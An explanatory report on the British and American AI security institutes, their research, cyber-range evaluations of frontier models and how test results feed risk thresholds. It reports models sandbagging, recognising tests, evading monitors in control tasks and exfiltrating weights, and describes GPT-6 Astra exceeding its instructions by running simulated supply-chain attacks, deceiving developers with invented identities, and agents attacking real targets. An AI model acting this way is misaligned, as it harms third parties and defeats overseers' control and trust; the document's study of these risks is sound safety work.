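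The American institute also has a commercial role that its British counterpart lacks. NIST calls it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, and expects it to oppose burdensome foreign regulation and help secure American dominance of international standards. Testing can conflict with opposing foreign regulation, because publishing evidence of a serious fault in an American model may strengthen the case for the rules the institute is supposed to resist.

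### Institutes in other countries

The British and American institutes are unusual in having dropped "safety" from their names. Most of their counterparts have kept it.

| Country | Body and starting year | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Coordinates public bodies and publishes guidance on evaluation |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Tests AI and researches its risks within a state-funded research institute |
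| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Researches testing and safeguards from a base at Nanyang Technological University |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Funds independent research and runs projects on government priorities |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, 2025 | Links universities and other research bodies, with attention to Indian languages and conditions |
| France | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA), 2025 | Coordinates existing state bodies for cybersecurity, computing research and measurement |
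| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute, 2026 | Tests advanced AI and advises government on its risks |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association, 2025 | Brings together universities and research bodies, and represents them abroad |

France and India built networks from existing organisations. This is cheaper than hiring a hundred specialists, but a network may struggle to test a model in the few days before its release. China's association has no single government laboratory at its centre, so it is a counterpart rather than an institute in the British sense.

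### What the British institute researches

The AI Security Institute published its priorities in *Our Research Agenda* three months after it was renamed. It listed six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Separate teams work on safeguards, control and alignment. The institute withheld some of its methods and aims because they are sensitive.

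Its cyber researchers start with a possible attack, such as one on a power network, and work out which abilities an attacker would need from a model. They then build tests for those abilities, and by May 2025 they had more than 80 automated ones. These are quick to run but can miss what a skilled attacker would get out of the model, so specialists in hacking and AI also probe it by hand.

"Dual-use science" mainly means chemistry and biology, where the same knowledge can help make a medicine or a weapon. The agenda gave no details of this work, but the institute has since published some. One way to make a biological model safer is to remove dangerous material from its training data. In October 2026 the institute reported that this worked well and selectively for openly released protein models, but that further training might undo the protection, a serious weakness in an open model. The study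 appears in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, along with another that tested whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from published papers, which would make restricting access to the original tools less effective.

The institute studied criminal uses of AI by writing questions that asked for technical help with offences such as hiding embezzlement from auditors. It reworded the questions many times and put them to a range of models. Another model then graded each response as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. This method measures how readily a model complies but not how much it helps, since a substantial answer may contain only what a criminal could find with a search engine. The institute therefore planned studies comparing people who use AI with people who have only internet search.

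The safeguards team develops the jailbreaks described earlier and also studies defences. In its AgentHarm test, leading models often carried out malicious tasks as agents even without a jailbreak, and jailbroken agents remained competent enough to complete tasks with several steps. A safeguard that works in conversation may therefore fail once the model has tools.

### Research on autonomy, control and alignment

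The institute also studies whether models could escape human oversight. Its RepliBench test uses 50 tasks to measure the smaller abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one task, the model has to smuggle out model weights while doing legitimate work, without another model detecting it.

Such tests fail if a model hides what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute is worried about one form in which a model misbehaves only very rarely. If a model sabotages its work at random in one of every 10,000 runs, a tester who watches 500 runs has about a 95% chance of seeing no sabotage. A company that uses the model a million times a day should expect about 100 cases daily. A model might also underperform because it recognises the test. In April 2026 the institute placed an open-source agent in an isolated test environment and found that the agent could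 identify the institute by name, work out who was operating it and reconstruct some of the institute's recent research.

Control researchers assume that a model may try to do harm and look for ways to stop it, such as restricting its access or having another model watch it. The institute built ControlArena, a set of simulated workplaces that resemble an AI developer's systems. In each, an agent has an ordinary job and a secret task, such as stealing weights or sabotaging safety research, and the researchers test whether monitors catch the agent attempting the secret task. By July 2026 the institute was also testing monitors that frontier companies use internally.

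Alignment research aims to produce models that do not try to cause harm. The institute has concentrated on honesty, because a deceptive model could conceal other faults. It studies methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides so that a person can judge an answer too complex for them to check alone. However, a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest opponent would take impractically long to refute it.

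The control and alignment teams both write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. For example, a case that an agent will not leak secrets might rest on three claims: that testers drew out the agent's full ability to leak, that the monitoring will work as well in use as it did in the test, and that the developer has allowed for a margin of error. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can see which claim to challenge. But this structure does not make weak assumptions stronger, and the first claim is especially hard to establish if the agent may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests).

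### Societal effects and research grants

The institute continued to study AI's effects on society after its move to security. Its 2025 agenda added work on societal resilience, covering risks such as excessive reliance on AI, unstable markets and threats to jobs. The human influence team studies whether chatbots can manipulate people or encourage emotional dependence. In December 2025 *Science* published the institute's research on how conversational AI persuades people, and *The New York Times* reported that the institute had found chatbots could shift political opinions.

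These subjects are only loosely connected to national security, so the institute's research is broader than its name suggests. Ministers may have kept them because persuasion could help a foreign state interfere in an election, but the institute has also studied whether AI makes office workers more productive.

The institute also funds other researchers. The Alignment Project, its largest grant programme, announced funding for 60 projects in February 2026, with £27 million from the institute and its partners. Researchers can receive up to £1 million, according to the UK government, and Amazon's cloud business has provided computing credits. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a smaller £5 million programme that offers up to £200,000 per project for work on subjects such as misuse and protecting critical systems.

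In March 2025 the AI Security Institute warned in *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that the gap between what AI can do and the available protections was "growing fast". Its £27 million in grants let it draw on mathematicians and social scientists whom it could not hire. But that sum is small beside the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train one frontier model, so the grants are unlikely to close the gap by themselves.

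### What the American institute researches

Much of the American institute's research concerns how to test AI properly. In 2026 it published NIST AI 800-3, which argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to interpret their results. Suppose an AI model answers 70 of 100 chemistry questions correctly. If a buyer cares only about those 100 questions, the model's accuracy is exactly 70%. If the questions are a random sample of all the chemistry the buyer might ask about, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%, so a rival that scores 74% may be no better.

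Another publication, NIST AI 800-4, lists the difficulties of monitoring AI after release. The institute has also studied agents cheating on tests. An agent that finds the answer to a hacking exercise online gets the same score as one that solves the exercise, so evaluators need to read the record of what the agent did.

The institute has moved from testing whether attackers can hijack agents to preparing standards for them. NIST describes an initiative meant to ensure that agents can act securely for their users and work with one another's systems. The second aim is mainly commercial, but it also affects security. If agents from different companies have a common way to prove whom they represent, a bank can more easily reject one that has no authority to move a customer's money.

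The institute has also become the government's main public evaluator of Chinese models. It tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, then Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and, with the British institute, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Britain has a similar interest in testing foreign models but does not frame it as competition. When the British institute changed its name, Kyle told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed.

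### DualChem

In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, the first test from its research agreement with the American institute. DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry with both legitimate and dangerous uses, such as how to synthesise a substance, whereas earlier tests mostly contained openly harmful requests. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

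Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half of the 600 questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. Their judgments of a question's danger often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified a dangerous use for a question, it usually answered.

Models are sometimes right to answer, because most people who ask how to make a chemical have a lawful reason, and a model that refused every such question would be useless to chemists. Scale's researchers expected the models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. This is more worrying than the answers themselves, because the models seemed able to notice a danger without taking it into account.

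The accuracy scores are harder to interpret because Scale wanted to learn how much a model helps a novice, and a correct answer alone doesn't establish that. The novice may not understand the answer, may lack the equipment to use it, or could have found it in a textbook. Measuring how much the model helps would require an experiment comparing people with and without it. DualChem can quickly show which models are worth testing this way.

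Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them, which makes the scores more trustworthy but harder for outsiders to check. Scale also has an interest in the test's success. Its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests in any field the government wanted.

### What survived the renamings

The British institute's first programme covered dangerous abilities, effects on society, safeguards and loss of control, and the institute still works on all four. It has dropped bias and discrimination from its work on society but still studies psychological harm and the manipulation of voters. The main additions are the criminal misuse team and a larger programme of research into solutions.

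The second renaming of the US safety institute barely changed its mission. *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a Purdue University page about one of its partners, still has the mission statement from when the safety institute was called CAISI. Under that statement, the institute would help with "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". The current statement is the same except that "SI" replaces "AI".

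The first American renaming, in June 2025, changed more. The institute continued to test for dangerous abilities, work on agent hijacking and cooperate with Britain. But its present remit does not mention ways to authenticate AI-generated content, one of its original tasks. The remit also focuses the institute on "demonstrable risks", and names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That wording favours dangers that testers can show today over those that may come with more capable models. The joint guidance on control incidents suggests that the institute can still work on a less familiar danger once it has caused damage.

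### The international network

The institutes began to work together formally in November 2024, when they founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China have counterparts but do not belong to the network.

In 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They examined the model's general academic knowledge, performance in several languages and tendency to make up facts when summarising a text. The main finding was that small differences in method, or in how a tester set up the model, could change the results. If one institute scores a model at 62% and another scores it at 70%, the difference may come from how they worded the instructions. A rule that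 took effect at 65% would then apply in one country but not the other.

By July 2025 the members had moved on to harder joint tests, which checked agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Agents are harder to test consistently because the results also depend on which tools an agent has, how long it may work and how many attempts it gets.

The network changed its chair and name in 2025. Elizabeth Kelly, the previous chair, had left the American institute after the change of administration. In July the members elected Oliver Ilott, then director of the British institute, to replace her, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. After a meeting in San Diego in December, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to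 share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

"Measurement" is a narrower aim than "safety", but governments with different politics can share it. The United States stayed in the network and hosted the San Diego meeting. In February 2026 NIST tied its international work to promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. Britain and the EU could still agree with the United States on how to report test scores, even if they objected to much of that agenda.

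The network published a list of key practices and open questions that same month. In July 2026 it met in Seoul and issued the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which gives further guidance on automated tests of language models. The document advises evaluators to record the exact model, settings, instructions and scoring method they used, and to look through individual results for errors. If the three institutes had followed this advice in 2024, they could have traced their differences more easily.

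The guidance covers only existing tests with multiple-choice or open-ended questions. As the Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* points out, the guidance excludes tests of agents, red-teaming of safeguards and studies of how much AI helps people. It also does not explain how to interpret results. The members have therefore agreed on how to run the simplest tests, but security decisions depend mostly on the kinds the guidance omits.

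## What cyber tests of AI models measure

Institutes usually have to test a model as an agent to find out whether it can hack, because breaking into a network takes tools and many steps. The international guidance on testing does not yet cover agents, so each institute sets up these tests in its own way. The same model can pass or fail depending on its tools, its budget and the network it attacks.

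### Exercises, exploits and cyber ranges

| Kind of test | What the model has to do | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Short exercise, or "capture the flag" | Find and exploit a weakness in a small system | The model retrieves a hidden piece of data, the flag |
| Vulnerability discovery | Search software for flaws that nobody has pointed out | A checker confirms that the flaw is real |
| Exploit development | Turn a known flaw into a working attack | The attack works |
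| Cyber range | Carry out a whole attack on a simulated network | The model reaches a set goal, such as control of the network |

Short exercises are easy to repeat, but each tests only a few skills. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level exercises in April 2026. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

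A real attack links dozens of steps across several computers, and a model that is good at each step may still fail overall. If it had a 97% chance of completing each of 32 steps and could not recover from a mistake, it would finish the attack only 38% of the time. Cyber ranges therefore also test whether a model can plan and recover when something goes wrong.

Vulnerability discovery is harder to score because there is no answer key, so somebody has to check each flaw the model reports. Tests of exploit development avoid this by giving the model the flaw. The British and American institutes used one such test, ExploitBench, on Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A good score on ExploitBench does not show that a model can find flaws itself.

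### From access to a score

Cyber evaluations often test a model with its safeguards reduced. AISI disables developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block hacking, according to an incident report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. If the filters stayed on, a failed attack could mean that the model lacked the skill or that a filter had stopped it. But results without filters don't show what ordinary customers can do with the public version.

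Testers also need to record the exact version of a model they test. Soon after AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, it received a later snapshot of the same model, which did better.

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to take it over completely. AISI planted a weak route for it to find, and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

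The model then needs tools and a computing budget. Software called a scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. On the two ranges, AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so a larger budget would probably have raised its score.

AISI used to give some agents internet access because real attackers have it. After agents used that access against real targets in July 2026, the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed its test design, which allowed it to resume most of the paused tests. The new limits make testing safer but less realistic, since an agent without internet access cannot look up a manual or download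 a missing tool.

Testers run each test several times because a model makes different choices each time. They can count completed attacks or the steps completed in each attempt. Counting steps gives more information because it distinguishes a model that always stops at step 31 from one that always stops at step 2, even though neither completes an attack. In April, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

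### Three successes in ten attempts

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the earlier version. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer version of Mythos Preview may well have been better than the earlier one, but ten attempts are too few to establish that.

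Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. A model with a true success rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in ten attempts only about 2.5% of the time, so 7% is the lower end of the interval for a result of 3 out of 10. A model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about 2.5% of the time, so 65% is the upper end.

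| Result | Compatible true success rates |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The intervals for 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 overlap widely. Overlap alone does not rule out a real difference, but a direct comparison also shows that luck could explain the gap. If two equally good versions had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, 10 attempts each, one would have at least three more successes than the other about 37% of the time.

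To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement from 30% to 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version. Those attempts could use more than eight billion tokens at the maximum budget.

The newer version also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which makes an improvement more likely because the earlier version had never finished it. But even hundreds of attempts on these two ranges would not show how often the model would succeed against other networks, because the confidence intervals cover only the variation between attempts at the same task.

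### How fast task length is growing

AISI also measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. It first estimates how long each of its short exercises would take a human expert, using timed human attempts for over a third of them and experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses each model's success rates to calculate a "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task.

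In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut this estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth in task length from nearly threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. In May AISI could not tell whether these models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

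The February estimate did not depend on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two other groups found similar rates:

- AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks.
- Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

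Lyptus measured the task length at which models succeed half the time, so its time horizons can't be compared directly with AISI's. The growth rates are easier to compare. At all three rates, task length at least quadruples in a year.

The newest models have made AISI's measure less useful. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. The institute could therefore tell that the model's time horizon was long, but not how long. Without the token limit, the best models' success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

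Task length is also an imperfect measure of how difficult a task is for models. They struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and they easily complete others that people find hard.

### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. It expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But on 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. A technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

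Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and the institute did not deliberately add a way to break in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models started on a computer equipped for hacking but had no login details for the company's network. To succeed, they had to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research section's main administrator account.

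Both Astra models ran experiments to find weaknesses and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Headlines mostly quoted GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some reports contrasted those five hours with the five months people had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares solving a test with building one. A fair comparison would need professional hackers to attack the same network.

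The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be explained by luck. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only five of the 17 attempts, the probability that all five failures would be GPT-5.6 Sol's by chance would be about one in 6,000.

The test did not measure quite what AISI intended, because a router setting let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that helps protect stored passwords, because the feature did not work well in the simulation.

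The result therefore shows what the models can do once an attacker has a foothold, but not how well they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

### Attacks that nobody requested

The range tests measure what a model can do when told to attack. In September 2026 AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra, told only to complete a cyber evaluation, would attack targets outside that evaluation (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block such attacks.

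AISI used a tool called Petri, in which other language models simulate everything the agent encounters, including the responses to its commands and messages. Nothing the agent sends reaches a real computer or person, so AISI could let it continue without risking another real break-in.

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the victim gets from someone else. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra delivered malicious code to simulated open-source projects, invented identities to deceive their developers, and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

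The rate depends partly on what the testers told the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. The two older models never asked. A clear refusal might have lowered the rate. But the model still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets after the institute rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems.

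These percentages measure how often a model tries to exceed its limits, not how skilled it is. Because another model made up the responses, the simulation is weak evidence that an attack would work on a real project. It is stronger evidence that GPT-6 Astra will try one under some instructions. OpenAI's usual safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, so the figures do not apply directly to its public service.

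### Defenders, real networks and motives

AISI's ranges lack some obstacles that a real attacker faces. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but nobody watched for intruders or responded to them. The April test of The Last Ones did not penalize a model for actions that would have set off an alarm. A noisy attack might therefore succeed on the range but fail at a bank whose security team disconnects the affected computer within minutes.

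Real networks also differ in ways that can help an attacker. Zero Energy was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. Employees can be tricked into giving away passwords, and old machines may have unrepaired flaws. But an attacker may need longer to find the way to valuable data in a large network.

Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

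Cyber tests also leave out human motives. A tester gives the model a target and a reason to attack it, whereas outside the test, someone has to want to carry out the attack and get the model to help despite its safeguards.

According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to predict harm from scores alone, but it does not show that the scores overstate the models' abilities, because safeguards may have prevented harm or criminals may not yet have learned to use the models.

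### Models that notice the test or exploit the scoring

A model that recognises a test of its abilities may deliberately underperform. In a simulation like the September one, it might behave well because it suspects someone is watching, or attack more freely because it believes nobody can be hurt. The true rate of unsanctioned attacks could therefore be higher or lower than 29.2%. AISI considered this the main limitation of its results, but still thought it possible that GPT-6 Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

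Testers can look for signs of test awareness in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. But a model can be aware of a test without writing that down. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* stresses the importance of developing ways to audit a model's behaviour beyond reading its chain of thought.

Models can also cheat on tests, a problem the American institute has studied. Training that rewards a model for high scores, however the model gets them, can make cheating more likely. Testers should discard or rescore any run in which the model succeeded without using the skill they wanted to measure.

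The router fault in Zero Energy is a less clear case. The models used real hacking skills to exploit it, and a criminal would do the same on a real network with that fault. But the models' success is weaker evidence of how they would do on a network without it.

### Why failure is weak evidence

A successful attack shows that the model can carry it out under the conditions of the test. A failure is harder to interpret, because it may be due to bad luck, a small budget or poor tools. For example, a model that succeeds on one attempt in five has about an 11% chance of failing ten in a row.

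The token budget can affect how reliably a model solves a task. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt but was less reliable on the sixth. Without the limit, it solved the sixth every time too. Thesis9 reports that AISI thought GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

A model can also fail before it reaches the part of the test that matters. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary office computers in the Cooling Tower test, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

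AISI described its Zero Energy findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is a reasonable description of the models' abilities, because better tools or a larger budget could improve the results. But the models might do worse against a real company, because its security team could stop them.

The institute also did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. A skilled criminal who chose the target, corrected the model's mistakes and took over when it got stuck might complete attacks that the model fails to complete alone.

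## How test results become risk tiers and legal duties

A test score alone does not oblige anyone to act. AISI can report that a model took over a simulated network in six of ten attempts, but a law has to state who must act and how. Regulators and developers can connect test results to legal duties by estimating risk, the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its size. They start with a measured ability and describe how someone could use it to cause harm. They then set the most risk they will accept and work out which protection would keep the risk below that threshold.

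### From a score to a required protection

Suppose criminals attack a country's hospitals 200 times a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs a hospital £1 million. (These numbers are invented.) The expected loss is 200 × 0.02 × £1 million, or £4 million a year. If the criminals then use a new model that raises their success rate to 6%, the expected loss rises to £12 million, so the model adds £8 million.

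The government decides that no model may add more than £2 million a year to the hospitals' losses. The developer can use that threshold to work out how good its protection has to be. If safeguards and customer checks keep the model out of 150 of the 200 attacks, three of those 150 will succeed, and so will three of the 50 that still have AI help. Six successes cost £6 million, £2 million more than before. The developer therefore has to keep its model out of at least three quarters of the attacks. It also has to protect the weights from theft.

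The model and its test score are the same in every row of this table except the first, but the expected loss varies widely.

| What happens | Attacks a year | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals have no AI help | 200 | 2% | £1 million | £4 million |
| The same criminals use the model | 200 | 6% | £1 million | £12 million |
| The model also attracts new attackers | 600 | 6% | £1 million | £36 million |
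| The new attackers choose smaller victims | 600 | 6% | £200,000 | £7.2 million |
| Hospitals strengthen their networks | 200 | 3% | £1 million | £6 million |

A cyber test helps estimate only the success rate of attacks, and only for networks defended like the one tested. The government would need police records and incident reports to estimate the number of attacks, hospital accounts or insurance claims to estimate the losses, and inspections of real hospital networks to learn how well they are defended.

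The result also depends on which other models criminals can already use. If a rival has released an equally capable model without restrictions, the expected loss is already £12 million and another such model adds nothing to it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that OpenAI's safety policy takes this "marginal risk" into account. The arithmetic is correct for each company, but if every developer relied on it, only the first to release such a model would have to take precautions.

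### Published models of AI-aided cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of calculation for nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It multiplied four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. It divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. Experts estimated a range for how much each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task. A computer then drew random values from those ranges to produce a distribution of losses.

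With the best models of autumn 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most for phishing. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from AI producing more attacks, and in others from AI making attacks more successful or more damaging.

The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the size of the losses than about the chance of success, and the disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues warn that this difference may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no upper limit. But we would also expect it if a benchmark contains little information about how many people will turn to crime.

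Human experts assessed only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The researchers had approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. These simulated experts also assessed the scenario given to the human experts, who predicted much larger increases in risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts estimated that AI reduced the risk in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. They reasoned that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the original data supported, which lowered the averages. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

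Anterola and colleagues estimated the worldwide harm from a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year without AI, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A calculation based only on losses reported to the FBI, which were $16.6 billion in 2024, would have started far lower. They estimated that the model would add about $68 billion a year if any customer could use it. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what an open service would allow.

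These figures are also illustrative. Anterola and colleagues chose their own values for attack numbers, success rates and the effect of restricted access, and they counted no benefit from defenders' use of AI. About 73% of the estimated added harm comes from phishing, business email fraud and common malware. Their main evidence of the model's ability is its performance on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack range. The range tests none of these attacks, so the ability that testers measured best accounts for a minority of the estimated harm.

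An average can also obscure the risk of a catastrophe. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an attack that costs £4 billion has an expected annual loss of £4 million, the same as four ordinary hospital attacks. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses will exceed a given amount.

These risk models are too uncertain for a regulator to use them to set an exact threshold. They are more useful for finding where experts disagree. Two experts who argue about whether an AI model is "dangerous" may discover that they agree about how capable it is but disagree about how many criminals would pay for it, and an incident register could help settle that disagreement.

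### Use, computing power, company size and ability

Few laws calculate an expected loss. They usually sort AI by something easier to observe.

| Threshold based on | Example | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The EU's list of high-risk uses | A hiring tool, however simple the model behind it | A model that criminals use for hacking |
| Training compute | 10^25 operations in the EU, 10^26 in Illinois | Very large models, before anyone has tested them | Smaller models that are unusually capable |
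| Company size | Annual revenue above $500 million in Illinois | Companies that can pay for audits and security staff | A small company with a dangerous model |
| Measured ability | OpenAI's cyber levels | Models that can do the dangerous thing, whatever their size | Abilities that testers fail to draw out |

Training compute is a convenient measure because a developer knows it in advance and can hardly dispute it. But it becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities as training methods improve. For example, a model distilled from a stronger one can gain abilities with far less computing of its own. The threshold of 10^26 operations also covers more models every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful now exceed it, and that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If the frontier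 has moved far ahead by then, most of those 200 will be ordinary models still subject to frontier requirements.

Company size is a better guide to whether a developer can afford to comply with a duty than to how dangerous its models are. A revenue threshold spares start-ups the cost of an audit, but a start-up that publishes a capable model's weights can do as much damage as a large company.

A threshold based on a model's ability is closest to the danger the law is meant to prevent. It is also the hardest to administer, because the test result depends on the tools, the budget and the number of attempts, and a model may hide what it can do. Executive Order 14409 uses such a threshold for its "covered frontier models", but the benchmark is secret.

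It makes sense to use easily measured thresholds to decide who must test their models, and the test results to decide what protection those models need. A government cannot test every model on a cyber range, but it can require tests of every model above a certain amount of compute. It also needs the power, which the European Commission has, to extend that requirement to a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous.

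### The developers' own cyber levels

The best-known ability thresholds come from the developers themselves. Anterola and colleagues compared three companies' cyber levels as of July 2026.

| Policy | What a model must be able to do to reach the level |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in practice |
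| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic | No cyber level set |

OpenAI's levels depend on what a model can do, while Google's level depends on how much harm would follow. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's. In April 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and introduced the safeguards its policy requires. Claude Mythos Preview did better on the same cyber range that month, but crossed no threshold because Anthropic's policy did not have one. Anthropic restricted access anyway, but it had published no rule that outsiders could use to judge whether the restrictions were enough or when it might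 lift them.

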